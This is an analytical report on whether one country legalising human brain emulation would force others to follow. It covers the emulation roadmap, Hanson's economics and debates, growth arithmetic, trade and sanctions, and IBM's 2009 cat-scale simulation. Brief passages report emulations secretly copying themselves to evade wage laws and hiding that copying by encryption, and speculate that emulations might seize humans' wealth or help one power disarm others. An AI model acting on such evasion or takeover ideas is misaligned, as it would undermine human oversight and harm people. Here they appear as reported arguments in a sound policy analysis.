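# Would one country's permission to emulate human brains force others to follow?

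## What brain emulation is, and the claim that permission would spread

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, built from a scan of that brain and meant to behave as it does. Older texts call it an "upload", and the economist Robin Hanson calls it an "em". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. But a human emulation would be software, so anyone who had one good worker in this form could make a million copies and pay only for the computers to run them. This prospect leads to the claim that if one country let people make human emulations and put them to work, competition would push other governments to allow it too, whatever their first objections. In this report, that first country is called a permitting country, and any country whose law bans either making or using human emulations is called a forbidding country.

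Emulating a brain means copying its network of nerve cells, or neurons. Each neuron receives signals from others, and when these add up to enough, it fires a brief electrical pulse along a fibre called the axon to the neurons further on. Signals cross between neurons at junctions called synapses, which differ in strength and change with learning. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Biologists published the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986.

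### From a brain to a program

The standard plan for an emulation has three steps: scanning, translation and simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom drew it up at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute after a two-day workshop with specialists in neuroscience, microscopy and computing, and offered it as a first draft in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008).

Technicians would scan a brain by fixing the tissue chemically, cutting it into very thin slices and photographing each slice under an electron microscope. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), so the workshop's participants wanted images that resolve 5 nanometres in two directions and 50 in the third. The procedure destroys the brain, and with present methods it starts after death.

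Translation turns the pictures into a model. Software has to correct distortions, fill in lost data, trace each neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses, sort the cells into types and estimate the numbers that describe how each cell and synapse behaves. The result is a very large inventory of parts, with equations for how each part changes over time.

A computer then runs the model by holding the state of every part in memory and repeatedly updating it. The computer also simulates a body and surroundings, since a brain with nothing to sense or move would be of little use. An emulation can work even if it runs slowly. Engineers can express its speed as a slowdown factor, the seconds of computer time needed to simulate one second of brain activity. At a factor of ten, an emulated clerk would take ten hours to do an hour's work.

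Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a full list of the brain's parts and the local rules for each would be enough to reproduce memory, skill and character, without anyone having to explain how the brain thinks. Researchers would still need some understanding to know which parts matter and to test the result, but much less than they would need to design a mind from scratch.

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain might be emulated. Level 1 represents the mind as a set of high-level modules, as early AI programs did, with no neurons. At level 4, each cell is a spiking neuron model, a simplified equation that adds up its inputs and fires a pulse when they pass a threshold. Level 5 adds ion channels, currents and voltages, level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals, and the levels get finer until level 11, which models the quantum interactions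 between molecules. Finer models need enormous computers, but they rest on better-understood physics and require less insight into what each region of the brain does. In an informal poll on how much detail emulation would need, workshop participants leaned towards levels 4 to 6, though two thought that early emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9, where the model follows individual protein complexes.

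The poll rests on the assumption, which may be false, that a brain can be emulated without simulating all of its physics. One computer can imitate another without modelling the electric currents in its chips, because small variations in the currents do not affect the logic. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they assume that the brain has it at some level between the atom and the whole organ. Turbulent fluids do not have it, so one has to compute the small eddies to predict the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains are like that.

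Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) added recording the activity of living brains to the plan as a core capability, alongside mapping and modelling. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts or how readily each neuron fires, and nobody can yet reliably infer those values from the structure. Recordings could supply them, but researchers very rarely have both a recording and a wiring diagram from the same animal. Mapping of the human brain has barely begun. The largest piece reconstructed at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and researchers had fully proofread only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it.

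### Emulation and simulation

A brain simulation is any computer model of brain activity, including models that copy no individual brain and produce no behaviour. In 2009, IBM simulated a network the size of a cat's brain, but it did not copy the wiring of an actual cat or do anything that a cat does. Recent models of the fruit fly take their wiring from the connectome of a real fly, so they count as emulations, even though they are incomplete.

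Sandberg and Bostrom also define "simulate" and "emulate" more strictly. Suppose a system's internal state x changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and an observer sees the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within a small error. It emulates the first only if its internal rule is also f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would track its original for long. In practice, they therefore settle for a weaker standard, that the copy should behave as the original might have behaved given the same noise.

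Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. In the strict sense, this model only simulates the writer. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent a memory. An emulation would either recall the event or report having no memory of it.

The claim that permission would spread depends on whether an emulation can do a job. The roadmap covers this in its success criteria, which are numbered separately from its levels of detail. Level 4 is an emulation with the full range of normal human behaviour and learning, and level 5 is one recognisably like a particular person. Level 6a is an emulation that other people accept in some position in society, such as one that can do a human's whole job. Consciousness and personal identity are separate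 criteria, 6b and 6c, and an employer would need neither. The roadmap is the best-known plan for emulation, but it analyses only levels 1 to 5 and so leaves out the level that matters most for the economics. Sandberg and Bostrom say it is not obvious how far success at those levels would bring the rest.

### The claim as a chain

Shulman (2010) gives the clearest short statement of the claim in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, a paper mainly about groups of copied emulations whose members would let themselves be deleted for the good of the group. He argues that such groups would be so productive that they would take over an unregulated market. A government could forbid them, but at a large economic cost, and a country that allowed them might soon hold most of the world's economic and military power. Other nations "might abandon their regulations to avoid this outcome".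 He allows one exception, a global government strong enough to control the competition.

Generalised from self-sacrificing groups to emulated workers of any kind, the argument needs six things to be true.

1. Human emulation works. Somebody can scan a human brain and run a copy that does a person's job.
2. It pays. The copy's work is worth more than the cost of running it, and customers cannot get the same work more cheaply from people or from ordinary AI.
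3. Some country permits it.
4. The advantage to that country is large, and other countries cannot get it by buying emulated work from abroad.
5. Other countries cannot stop the permitting country or punish it enough to make it change course.
6. Forbidding countries respond by changing their own law.

The argument fails if any one of these conditions fails, so it is more fragile than it sounds when told as a story. For illustration, someone who gave each condition a 90 per cent chance, supposing the earlier ones held, would give all of them together a 53 per cent chance. At 80 per cent each, the figure would be 26 per cent. Even if a condition failed, permission could still spread. A second country might legalise emulation because its own citizens wanted it, without any foreign pressure.

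The first condition is scientific. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts that the first human brain will be emulated on a computer within the next few decades, but rules out the next few years. The forecast assumes that a good enough map of a brain captures what makes someone the person they are. Most neuroscientists believe something similar, but as Air & Space Magazine's *The Quest to Upload Your Mind Into the Digital Space* points out, it is still a hypothesis.

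Emulated workers would be economically attractive because training one emulated accountant would train every copy made afterwards, and on faster hardware the copies could work faster than any human. But 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* expects emulation to become possible this century "unless other forms of AI are created first". If they are, emulations would have to compete on price with them as well as with human workers.

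A simple argument for the third condition, which goes back to Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), is that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would eventually allow brain emulation.

The fourth condition is actually two, and the second is easy to miss. Emulated work would cross borders easily. A firm in a country that bans emulation could send a contract to an emulated lawyer abroad and have it back within minutes, much as firms now buy services from countries with lower wages. It could also move part of its business to a country that permits emulation, which is known as jurisdiction shopping. If citizens of the country with the ban got most of the benefit in these ways, their government would have less reason to change the law. The country would still forgo the tax revenue and profits, and it would depend on machines under someone else's control.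 Shulman does not discuss buying the work from abroad, so his version leaves open how much of the advantage a country would lose by banning emulation.

The last two conditions are about what governments can do and what they choose to do. For the fifth, the obvious tools are sanctions, treaties and, at the extreme, force. The sixth is a case of regulatory competition, in which governments change their rules to attract or keep business, talent or power that could go elsewhere. A government under strong pressure to change its rules may still keep them. It can subsidise losing industries, tax imports, or accept being poorer than its neighbour for the sake of something its voters care about more.

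### What the law would be permitting

"Allowing brain emulation" can mean at least three things. The mildest is allowing research simulation, in which scientists already run models of brain activity that copy no particular person.

Making a human emulation is a much bigger step. Someone has to give their brain to a process that destroys it, and the result is a program that may or may not be a person. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary of work by Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap, lists some questions a legislature would have to settle. Can the emulation suffer? When may its keepers switch it off or restart it? If several copies are running, what is the status of each, and what has happened if one stops?

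Employing copies also raises questions about ownership and pay. A 2021 commentary in JURIST discusses these using the television series *Upload*, in which a company owns the digital afterlife and everything its residents create there. It argues that without legal personhood, uploads could be forced into endless intellectual labour under threat of deletion, with no recourse to the courts. A law that gave emulations wages and the right to refuse work would also permit their employment, but on very different terms and at a different price.

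A country can grant some of these permissions without granting the others. It might let a family run a single emulation of a dead relative but forbid anyone to copy it, and Hanson treated bans on uploading and copying as separate measures. Another country might outlaw scanning its own citizens but let firms run copies of people scanned elsewhere. The economic argument applies mainly to permission to employ emulations, since an emulation that nobody may copy or hire out adds little to national income. A country relaxing its rules on research would not be an example of what the claim predicts.

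### Economic pressure and military pressure

Shulman links economic power to military power because an emulation economy could grow very quickly. He draws on Hanson's models, in which such an economy might double in size every few weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would be about 8,000 times as large after a year. Such a lead would give a country a military advantage whether or not it sought one, and Shulman thinks a big enough one could let the leading power disarm the rest. Hanson, however, saw no clear military implications beyond the speed of the change and the general risks of upheaval, because emulated soldiers would make labour cheaper but could favour either attack or defence.

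With slower growth, economic and military pressure become distinct. Economic pressure is the prospect of losing income, firms and skilled people, which affects a government through its budget and its voters. Trade can relieve it. Military pressure is the fear of coercion or defeat, and trade does much less to relieve it, because a rival will not reliably sell the emulated staff officers and weapons designers that give it an edge. The Observer Research Foundation (2026) warns that emulations in military or government systems could make decisions faster than humans can and so raise the risk of escalation. A government worried mainly about military pressure could let its armed forces run emulations and keep the ban for everyone else.

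## Robin Hanson's argument that some country would allow it

Hanson made his version of the argument in *If Uploads Come First*, sixteen years before Shulman made his. It rests mainly on what cheap copying would do to wages and wealth, and has almost nothing to do with armies.

### Cheap copies, low wages, more wealth

The 1994 paper's argument is conditional, as its title indicates. Hanson assumed that artificial intelligence would prove very hard to design, so engineers could copy a brain before anyone could write a program to match one. People's work would therefore still be valuable when the first emulations appeared. Hanson (2016) kept this assumption in *The Age of Em*, a book he revised in 2018, and supposed that other AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived. The assumption is now the weakest part of the scenario. *Will whole brain emulation matter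 for the AI transition?*, an analysis from April 2026, puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest and finds essentially no overlap with the dates experts give for general AI. Most of the economics would still hold for any worker that a computer can copy cheaply.

Hanson's main example is an emulated contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a second copy of her. She has no strong feelings about having more of herself around, so she cares only whether the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wage covers some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, she would agree even if the copy had to borrow money for its own computer and repay it from its earnings. She has the same reason to agree to each further copy until the wage for contract lawyers falls to her minimum. Other emulated lawyers might refuse to copy themselves,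 but a few willing ones are enough to set the wage for everybody. The world ends up with more contract lawyers than ever, a large fraction of them copies of one woman, and many of the original lawyers are out of work.

Copies need no childhood or schooling, so their number can grow as fast as factories can make computers. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* similarly argues that populations of digital minds in general could change as much in a fraction of one human lifetime as human populations do over centuries. Hanson expected some lag, because people learn most jobs by watching co-workers and because emulations without good bodies would threaten programmers before janitors. But he expected wages to fall for ordinary people as well as for emulations. *The Age of Em* roughly estimates that nearly all wages would drop to within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware once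 emulations of about a thousand different people were competing for jobs and a thousand useful tweaks to their minds were available.

Total wealth would rise even though each worker earned less, because having far more workers would make land, buildings, company shares and loans to emulations more valuable. An ordinary person who owned a little of everything would lose a salary but gain more than that from these assets. Someone who owned nothing but the ability to work would get poorer. Hanson concluded that allowing emulation could make almost everyone better off. For that to happen, the law would have to let investors lend to emulations and collect the debts, and financial markets would have to let people swap part of their future wages for shares. He admitted that people might fail to diversify and then demand that politicians fix their mistake.

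### A ban that only delays

Hanson expected a hostile reaction to brain emulation. Voters who already disliked competing with foreign workers would face "machine-people" with strange values, and might outlaw emulation, copying, or both. He thought a ban would only change when emulation arrived, since he expected some other country to allow it. Even a world government might fail to detect copying hidden by encryption.

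He also thought that delay would do harm. If politicians held up emulation while engineers went on improving computers, the first emulation would be fast and cheap to copy from the first day. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people emulated might then fill almost every kind of job before anyone else had a chance. The change would also be more sudden, because the supporting technologies would already be mature, and sudden changes risk military and social instability. *The Age of Em* adds that the effects depend on which of three technologies arrives last. If it is computers, people see the change coming and many can take part. If it is scanning, people still see it coming, but few can take part. If it is models of brain cells, few can take part and the change comes as a surprise. By that reasoning, a long ban on scanning would make scanning arrive last instead of computers, so fewer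 people could take part.

Contrary to this argument, the years of delay need not be wasted. A government could use them to write the laws on lending and ownership that Hanson thinks people need, or to give every citizen some shares. The harm he describes also comes from a ban that holds nearly everywhere for a long time, which he thought unlikely.

If voters forced politicians to act, Hanson wanted the politicians to tax emulations and copies rather than forbid them, and to give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. Wealth would then grow more slowly than with no tax but faster than with no emulations. He noted that if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He also warned against very heavy taxes and against treating emulations as property, because he thought groups that live apart from the rest of society are the most likely to revolt.

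In his 1994 paper, Hanson argues that some country would allow brain emulation. He gives other governments reasons to want it, but he does not argue that they would have to allow it.

### The exchange with Hal Finney

That question came up in July 2000 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, in a thread called "Corporate Uploads Take Over". Hanson had proposed that companies would make most of the first emulations, since running them would become profitable well before most people could afford to be emulated without destroying their brains. Hal Finney (2000), a programmer, objected that the profits depend on the law. He argued that emulations with human rights would earn a company much less, and that if the procedure kills the original, legislators would have to let companies kill people for profit.

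Finney also thought it very plausible that people would vote to restrict emulation. Hanson had suggested that people can be blind to a wrong when it suits them. Finney agreed that moral views often align with economic interests, but he expected people who feared for their jobs to come to see emulation as wrong. He argued that much of the opposition to immigration comes from the same fear, and that emulations would seem far more threatening.

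Hanson answered the same day. He conceded that many scenarios were plausible, and said which one happened would depend on how much people owned apart from their wages and how far international politics allows some parties to lose out. If one nation could allow emulation and make most of its citizens rich, he asked, "how hard will other nations try to prevent them from doing this?"

Hanson left open whether other nations would stop the first country to allow emulation. Whether they would follow its example is a separate question, since a hostile alliance is at least as natural a response to a rich neighbour as imitation. Hanson could be right about the outcome even if Finney is right about voters in nearly every country, because one exception is enough to start the process. Finney's point defeats Hanson's claim only if voters everywhere restrict emulation, or if the countries that restrict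 it can act together against those that don't.

The next day Finney and Hanson argued about who would get the money. Finney wrote that each emulation might prefer a world with a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to one with a million copies earning a thousand dollars each, though the total is a billion dollars either way. Yet each may find it worthwhile to make one more copy, so they all end up poor while ordinary humans collect the gains. Hanson replied that any new competitor lowers the prices others can charge, that economists don't count this as a net loss to society, and that some redistribution exists which would leave every creature, emulated or not, better off. He may well be right, but a government would still have to carry out that redistribution. Foreign voters would be most tempted to follow a permitting country if its human citizens kept the gains, and less tempted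 if its emulations could vote and voted themselves a share.

### Free wage zones

Hanson came closer to the full claim in a 2006 email debate with the bioethicist James Hughes, which a journal published the next year (Hanson and Hughes (2007), in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*). Hughes had attacked Hanson's 1994 paper in a book. He wanted labour laws for emulations, limits on copying them, and strong regulation to slow things down if the economy started doubling every couple of weeks.

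Hanson replied with an example in which the hardware for one emulation costs $1 a year and the law sets the wage at $100. An emulated businessman who needs 10,000 workers would pay $1,000,000 a year to hire them legally. He could instead secretly make 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 a year, plus whatever he spends on hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to complain. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer capable of running an emulation efficiently. They would also have to make sure that no country became a "free wage zone", Hanson wrote, "so global governance would be required."

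Hughes, who had disputed nearly everything else, agreed. The example concerns a minimum wage, but it applies with more force to a ban, where no wage is legal. Hughes drew a different lesson from it than Hanson did, pointing out that people everywhere dodge taxes and wage laws and that nobody takes this as a reason to give up on law. He hoped that better information technology would make enforcement affordable. He also cited an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks outright bans too costly and prefers a "singleton", a single world authority that limits competition. Hanson conceded in *The Age of Em* that strong global coordination could restrict copying, though he thought the surveillance it required would be hard to manage. His view that a worldwide limit would be difficult is a weaker claim than the one people sometimes take from his work.

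### How fast, and where

Hanson explains his growth estimate most simply in *Brain emulation economies* (2015). The foraging economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 1,000, and today's economy has lately doubled about every 15. He argues that each extra machine now adds less than the one before because we can build machines quickly but can't raise and train people quickly, whereas factories in an emulation economy would make workers too.

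In a textbook formula, output is Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is the stock of machines and buildings and L is labour. If K doubles and L stays the same, output rises by only 26 per cent. If both double, output doubles, and it can keep doubling for as long as land, materials and energy hold out. The limit on growth is then how fast factories can reproduce themselves and their workforce. In *The Age of Em* Hanson estimates a doubling time of a few weeks by comparing the time factories now need to produce their own mass in goods with the historical trend in growth rates.

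Hanson expects most of this to happen in a handful of places. When a city doubles in size today, each inhabitant becomes about 10 per cent more productive, but traffic congestion costs per person rise by 34 per cent. Emulations can meet without travelling, so they could crowd into a few enormous cities, or even one. He writes in the book that the first cities to support emulations would gain an advantage, and according to Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he speculates that the first might emerge in Norway. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said that the change could take just five years once it began. He advised people to be ready to loosen regulation quickly so that the change would happen near them, and to consider teaching their children to be willing to emigrate.

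Hanson comes close to telling governments to compete. But if emulations gather in a few cities, as he expects, a country that legalises them after those cities have formed may not get one, and would then gain little. This suggests that a few countries would compete to legalise early, and that most others would have no strong reason to follow later.

The economist Bryan Caplan sharply criticized the growth estimate on Econlib in June 2016. He predicted that the global economy would never double in a year, much less in a month, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. He also said that Hanson lacked the extraordinary evidence such an extraordinary claim needs. In the comments, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked which bottleneck no amount of technology could double in a year, and pointed to molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build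 things molecule by molecule. Another reader, Elias Hakansson, argued that emulations need only hardware, electricity and networked buildings, and that doubling these every month seemed reasonable.

Caplan didn't name a particular bottleneck, and Yudkowsky relied on a technology that nobody has built. Caplan has the stronger case on present evidence, since power stations and chip plants take years to plan and build, and Hanson's figure for how fast a factory can produce its own mass leaves most of that out. But Caplan's prediction is about the whole world. A country with 0.1 per cent of world output could double its economy six times and add only about 6 per cent to the total, so one small economy could grow explosively for months without proving him wrong.

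### How much time other countries would have

Two invented examples show how the pressure to permit emulation depends on the rate of economic growth. In the first, two countries start with equal output. One permits emulation and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other forbids it and grows by 3 per cent. After ten years the first economy is 2.59 times its original size and the second 1.34 times, so the permitting country produces 1.93 times as much as the other. Voters in the forbidding country would certainly notice the gap, but they would have had ten years to debate the ban.

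In the second example, the permitting country starts with 0.1 per cent of world output and its economy doubles every month, while other economies don't grow. After five months its economy is still only about 3 per cent of the size of all the others combined, and foreign ministers could reasonably be paying more attention to other matters. After ten months it is as large as all the others combined.

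The time T that the permitting country's economy takes to grow by a factor of R relative to the rest of the world is T = ln(R) / (g − h), where g and h are the continuous growth rates of the permitting country and of everyone else. Suppose other governments notice the country when it reaches 1 per cent of world output and have to agree on a response before it reaches 10 per cent. Then R is 11. The table gives T for four growth rates, again as an illustration, with the rest of the world growing by 3 per cent a year.

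| Growth of the permitting economy | From 1% to 10% of world output | From 0.1% to half of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 36 years | 105 years |
| Doubles every year | 3.6 years | 10 years |
| Doubles every month | 3.5 months | 10 months |
| Doubles every week | 3.5 weeks | 10 weeks |

Governments often need years to negotiate a treaty, so 10 per cent growth would leave them time for several attempts. If the economy doubled every month, they would have to agree on a response before the first emulated worker started. Caplan argues that the world economy could grow no faster than roughly doubling every year. Even at that rate, a permitting country would catch up with everyone else within about ten years. If he is right, governments would have more time to agree on a collective response, but they would still be under pressure to follow.

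Very fast growth also makes it harder for other countries to follow. Hanson thinks the era of emulations might last only a year or two before something else replaces it, so a parliament that took two years to legalise emulation could finish just as the era ended. Other countries are most likely to change their laws if growth is fast enough to frighten their governments but slow enough to give them time to pass a bill. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that each emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and growth that fast would be impossible at that cost.

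### What a forbidding country could do instead

A country that banned making emulations could still buy their work from abroad, provided the ban didn't cover buying their services. In the July 2000 thread, Hanson imagined a human worker costing $50,000 a year and an emulation costing $500. If emulations compete as hard as he expects, their employers have to sell close to cost, and foreign customers pay the same low price as local ones. Most of the benefit then goes to buyers, wherever they live. Hanson's own account of falling wages thus weakens the case that a country must host emulations to gain from them.

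The best reply on Hanson's side is that the importing country's people could no longer sell much labour, so they would have to pay with minerals, land and the shares they already owned. Distance would also matter. In *The Age of Em* a typical emulation runs a thousand times faster than a human, and at that speed two of them need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. A distant firm could order a finished contract, but its staff could not keep up with the negotiations. Imports would also put the country's lawyers out of work as surely as legalising emulation would, so the ban would no longer protect the people who had voted for it.

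A tariff could protect them, but on Hanson's figures it would have to be 9,900 per cent to raise the price of a $500 emulation to that of a $50,000 human worker. A tariff of 1,000 per cent would make more sense. The emulation would then cost $5,500, still far less than a person, and the government would collect $5,000 for every year of work imported, which it could pay to people who had lost their jobs. This is close to Hanson's own advice to tax emulations and compensate the losers, except that the emulations are abroad. He could answer that a large gap between the legal price and the real one encourages cheating, as it did for John Smith, and that customs officers can't easily stop a contract that arrives as a file. The country that allowed emulations could also tax the same work before it left.

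Hanson thought voluntary boycotts were hopeless. Robert Bradbury, another member of the list, had suggested that campaigners might persuade the public to prefer services from "real" people. Hanson replied that people like goods and services and don't care much where they come from. That is probably true of most shoppers, but a country can impose a tariff whether or not shoppers care.

Investment is the most awkward of the alternatives for Hanson, because his case that ordinary people would benefit depends on the assets they own, and they can own assets abroad. Pension funds in a country that forbids emulation could buy shares in the permitting country's computer makers and lenders, and would collect the same dividends as local investors. But they might not be able to keep those dividends. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a critique of the book in Scientific American,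 calls it too optimistic to expect humans to live on such income, since very clever emulations should find a way to take it. Caplan feared worse if emulations turned out to have human psychology. They would live through years in a single day, so even a small risk of conflict in each of their generations would add up to a very high risk over a human generation.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares humans in an emulation economy to retirees. He argues that workers don't kill retirees and take their property partly because that would threaten the legal and financial order everybody relies on, and partly because workers have direct social ties to retirees. Foreign shareholders whose government has outlawed emulations would have few such ties to the emulations. Hanson could turn this into an argument for permission. He wrote in 1994 that the best way to keep the peace with emulations was to let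 them live and work among ordinary people, and a country that refused would be leaving its savings with a population it had shut out.

Sanctions answer the question Hanson put to Finney. A permitting country with 0.1 per cent of world output would face opponents with 999 times its output. It would probably have to import its computer chips, and since an emulation economy grows by adding hardware, a chip embargo would limit its growth. Hanson's side can reply that every government in the embargo would be giving up cheap goods and would prefer the others to bear that cost. Smugglers would also have a strong motive. The embargo would weaken every time the permitting economy doubled, so it would have to start early, when the country still looked harmless.

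All this depends on which country goes first. Hanson's premise that some country would allow emulation is convincing mainly because there are nearly two hundred governments and only one has to permit it. Most of them run small economies that import their chips, and a determined alliance could probably stop them. The United States or China could withstand an embargo far better, but the number of other countries doesn't make either of those two more likely to permit emulation.

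## IBM's cat-scale brain simulation of 2009

Hanson's economics assumes that human emulation already works. In November 2009, IBM made such emulation seem much closer by announcing a simulation of a network larger than a cat's cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of its higher processing. The US military had paid for the research, so anyone who expected a race to emulate people could think it had started.

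*The cat is out of the bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) describes two simulation runs on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of main memory. The first run had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, and the second had 900 million neurons and 9 trillion synapses. A cat's cortex has a little under a billion neurons and somewhat more than six trillion synapses. In its publicity, IBM rounded the result to a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses, which matches neither run.

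The slowdown factor depends on how often the neurons fire. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on a later simulator, gives a factor of about 643 in the first run for each hertz (one pulse a second) of average firing rate. So if the neurons fired once a second on average, Dawn needed nearly eleven minutes to simulate one second of activity. In *ACM Gordon Bell Prize for "The Cat is Out of the Bag"* (2009), Dharmendra Modha, who led the project, gave a factor of 83 for a model about 4.5 per cent the size of the human cortex. That is probably the second run, since 900 million neurons is 4.5 per cent of 20 billion, a common estimate for the human cortex. Adee (2009), in *IBM Unveils a New Brain Simulator*, reported 500 seconds for 5 seconds of activity, a factor of 100. IBM's press release nevertheless used the phrase "near real-time".

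### How the simulator worked

IBM's program, called C2, modeled each neuron as a single point with no branches. The neurons fired in spikes and adjusted their firing rate under continued input. Pulses took time to travel along the simulated axons. The synapses could learn by growing stronger when the sending neuron fired just before the receiving one, and weaker when it fired just after.

*FAQs and Summary* (Modha, 2007) explains how an earlier version of C2 reduced computation. The computer updated every neuron at each time step, but it updated a synapse only when a neuron at one end of it fired. Each neuron had thousands of synapses and most were idle at any moment, so this avoided a huge number of unnecessary calculations. It also meant that the simulation slowed down when the neurons fired more. The time step was 1 millisecond in 2007 and 0.1 milliseconds in 2009.

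The harder limit was memory, because the computer had to store the state of every synapse. The 2007 version used 16 bytes for each. At that size, 8.87 trillion synapses take up 142 of Dawn's 144 terabytes. The team made the model as big as the machine could hold, and a cat's brain was a convenient comparison for its size.

For the first run, the researchers used published measurements of how different types of cell in a cat's cortex tend to connect with each other and with the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. C2 connected its simulated neurons according to these statistics. The result resembled cat cortex on average, but because nobody had scanned a cat, it had none of the particular connections that make one cat's brain different from another's. It also had no separate areas for vision or movement. The team was still working on adding them and the long-distance fibres between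 them.

On the same day, IBM announced a second program, BlueMatter, which estimates the routes of long-distance fibres in a living human brain from magnetic resonance scans. It used data from real people, but the scans are far too coarse to show individual synapses, so BlueMatter couldn't supply the wiring for an emulation either.

The researchers found nearly perfect "weak scaling", meaning that the running time hardly changed when they enlarged the model and the computer together. To study the simulated activity, they fed the model a stimulus in the shape of the IBM logo and watched the response spread from one group of neurons to the next. Modha wrote that the pattern was remarkably similar to what experimenters see in real brains, but that the model wasn't learning the logo. The model also alternated between active and quiet periods, as brains do in sleep.

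"Cat-scale" therefore meant only that the simulation had at least as many neurons and synapses as a cat. It produced no cat behaviour, and Modha himself wrote that "the cat (-scale simulation) does not chase the rat".

C2 was roughly at level 4 of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which some workshop participants thought was detailed enough for emulation. Its simple neurons alone therefore don't rule it out as a step towards emulation, but it wasn't a copy of any particular brain.

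### Henry Markram's attack

Within days of the announcement, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and copied in reporters. He called the result a scam and "a hoax and a PR stunt" in the letter, which the GitHub user jbenet (2012) reposted. Markram ran Blue Brain, a project to simulate brain tissue in far more detail, which had begun in 2005 as a partnership with IBM. He objected that IBM's neurons had no branches and no detailed ion channels, the pores that carry current into and out of a real neuron. He wrote that anyone with a big enough computer could easily simulate a billion such simplified neurons, and that his own group had simulated tens of millions as a benchmark. He thought the model was not even close to an ant's brain in complexity.

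Markram was right about how much biology was missing, and Modha had never really disputed it. In a 2007 Q&A, Modha answered "No" to the question "Is it a Rat Brain?" and compared any simulation to a cartoon. Shortly before the 2009 announcement, he said that the new model was "really not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function", according to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as 'Hoax' by Rival Scientist* (2009). He presented it as a scientific instrument. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that he corrected "cat brain" to "cat-scale" with every journalist who interviewed him.

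Markram's claim that any simulator could have done the same is much weaker. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student on a team that competed with IBM in the same military programme, told IEEE Spectrum that he doubted other programs could handle 147,000 processors or 144 terabytes of memory. He was impressed that C2 divided the work so evenly that the load on each processor varied by only 0.3 per cent. The paper won a Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards achievements in high-performance computing, and as a computing achievement it deserved the prize. Colombo (2016), in *Why build a virtual brain?*, similarly argues that we learn something worth knowing about the performance of computers from such simulations.

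The charge of deceiving the public is harder to dismiss. The New Atlantis listed some of the press coverage in December 2009, including a report that the simulation was "significantly smarter than" a cat. Many such claims went beyond what the researchers had said, but the researchers had encouraged them by mentioning a cat in their paper's title. A title about nine trillion synapses would have been more accurate, but far fewer newspapers would have covered the paper.

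Markram's criticism also applied to his own project, as the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung pointed out in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from his book. Blue Brain represented each neuron with hundreds of electrical compartments, which was much more realistic than treating it as a point. But nobody had a connectome of the cortex, so Markram connected the simulated neurons at random where their branches touched. Blue Brain also had no clear test of success, and Seung asked how anyone could know that Markram wasn't a scammer too. For the worm *C. elegans*, biologists had the connectome but lacked good models of the neurons, and nobody had come close to simulating its whole nervous system.

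Seung concluded that simulating a brain takes both a connectome and a model of each type of neuron. IBM's simulation had neither in a form that could represent a particular animal. IEEE Spectrum noted that nobody in 2009 could simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water, and models built from a real fly's wiring came only years later.

Markram's predictions were no more cautious than Modha's. In July 2009 he told an audience in Oxford that he could simulate a human brain within ten years and would send a hologram to talk to them. Orbiter (2019) reported on the tenth anniversary that he had not succeeded.

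### What the military was paying for

DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, funded the work through a programme called SyNAPSE (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics), which began in late 2008 and aimed to develop new computer chips. An ordinary computer keeps its memory apart from its processor and uses much of its time and power moving data between them, whereas a synapse both stores and processes information. DARPA estimated in its call for proposals that computers were a million to a billion times less efficient than brains in complex real-world settings (quoted in Modha (2008), *IBM Awarded DARPA funding via SyNAPSE Program*).

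DARPA hoped to use the chips to process video, combine data from different sensors, control robots and help people make decisions. Defense One's *DARPA seeks to mimic in silicon the mammalian brain* (2008) describes a plan in five stages, ending with a set of chips that could drive a robot and interpret its surroundings as well as a cat does. That goal may help explain why IBM was so keen to reach the scale of a cat's brain.

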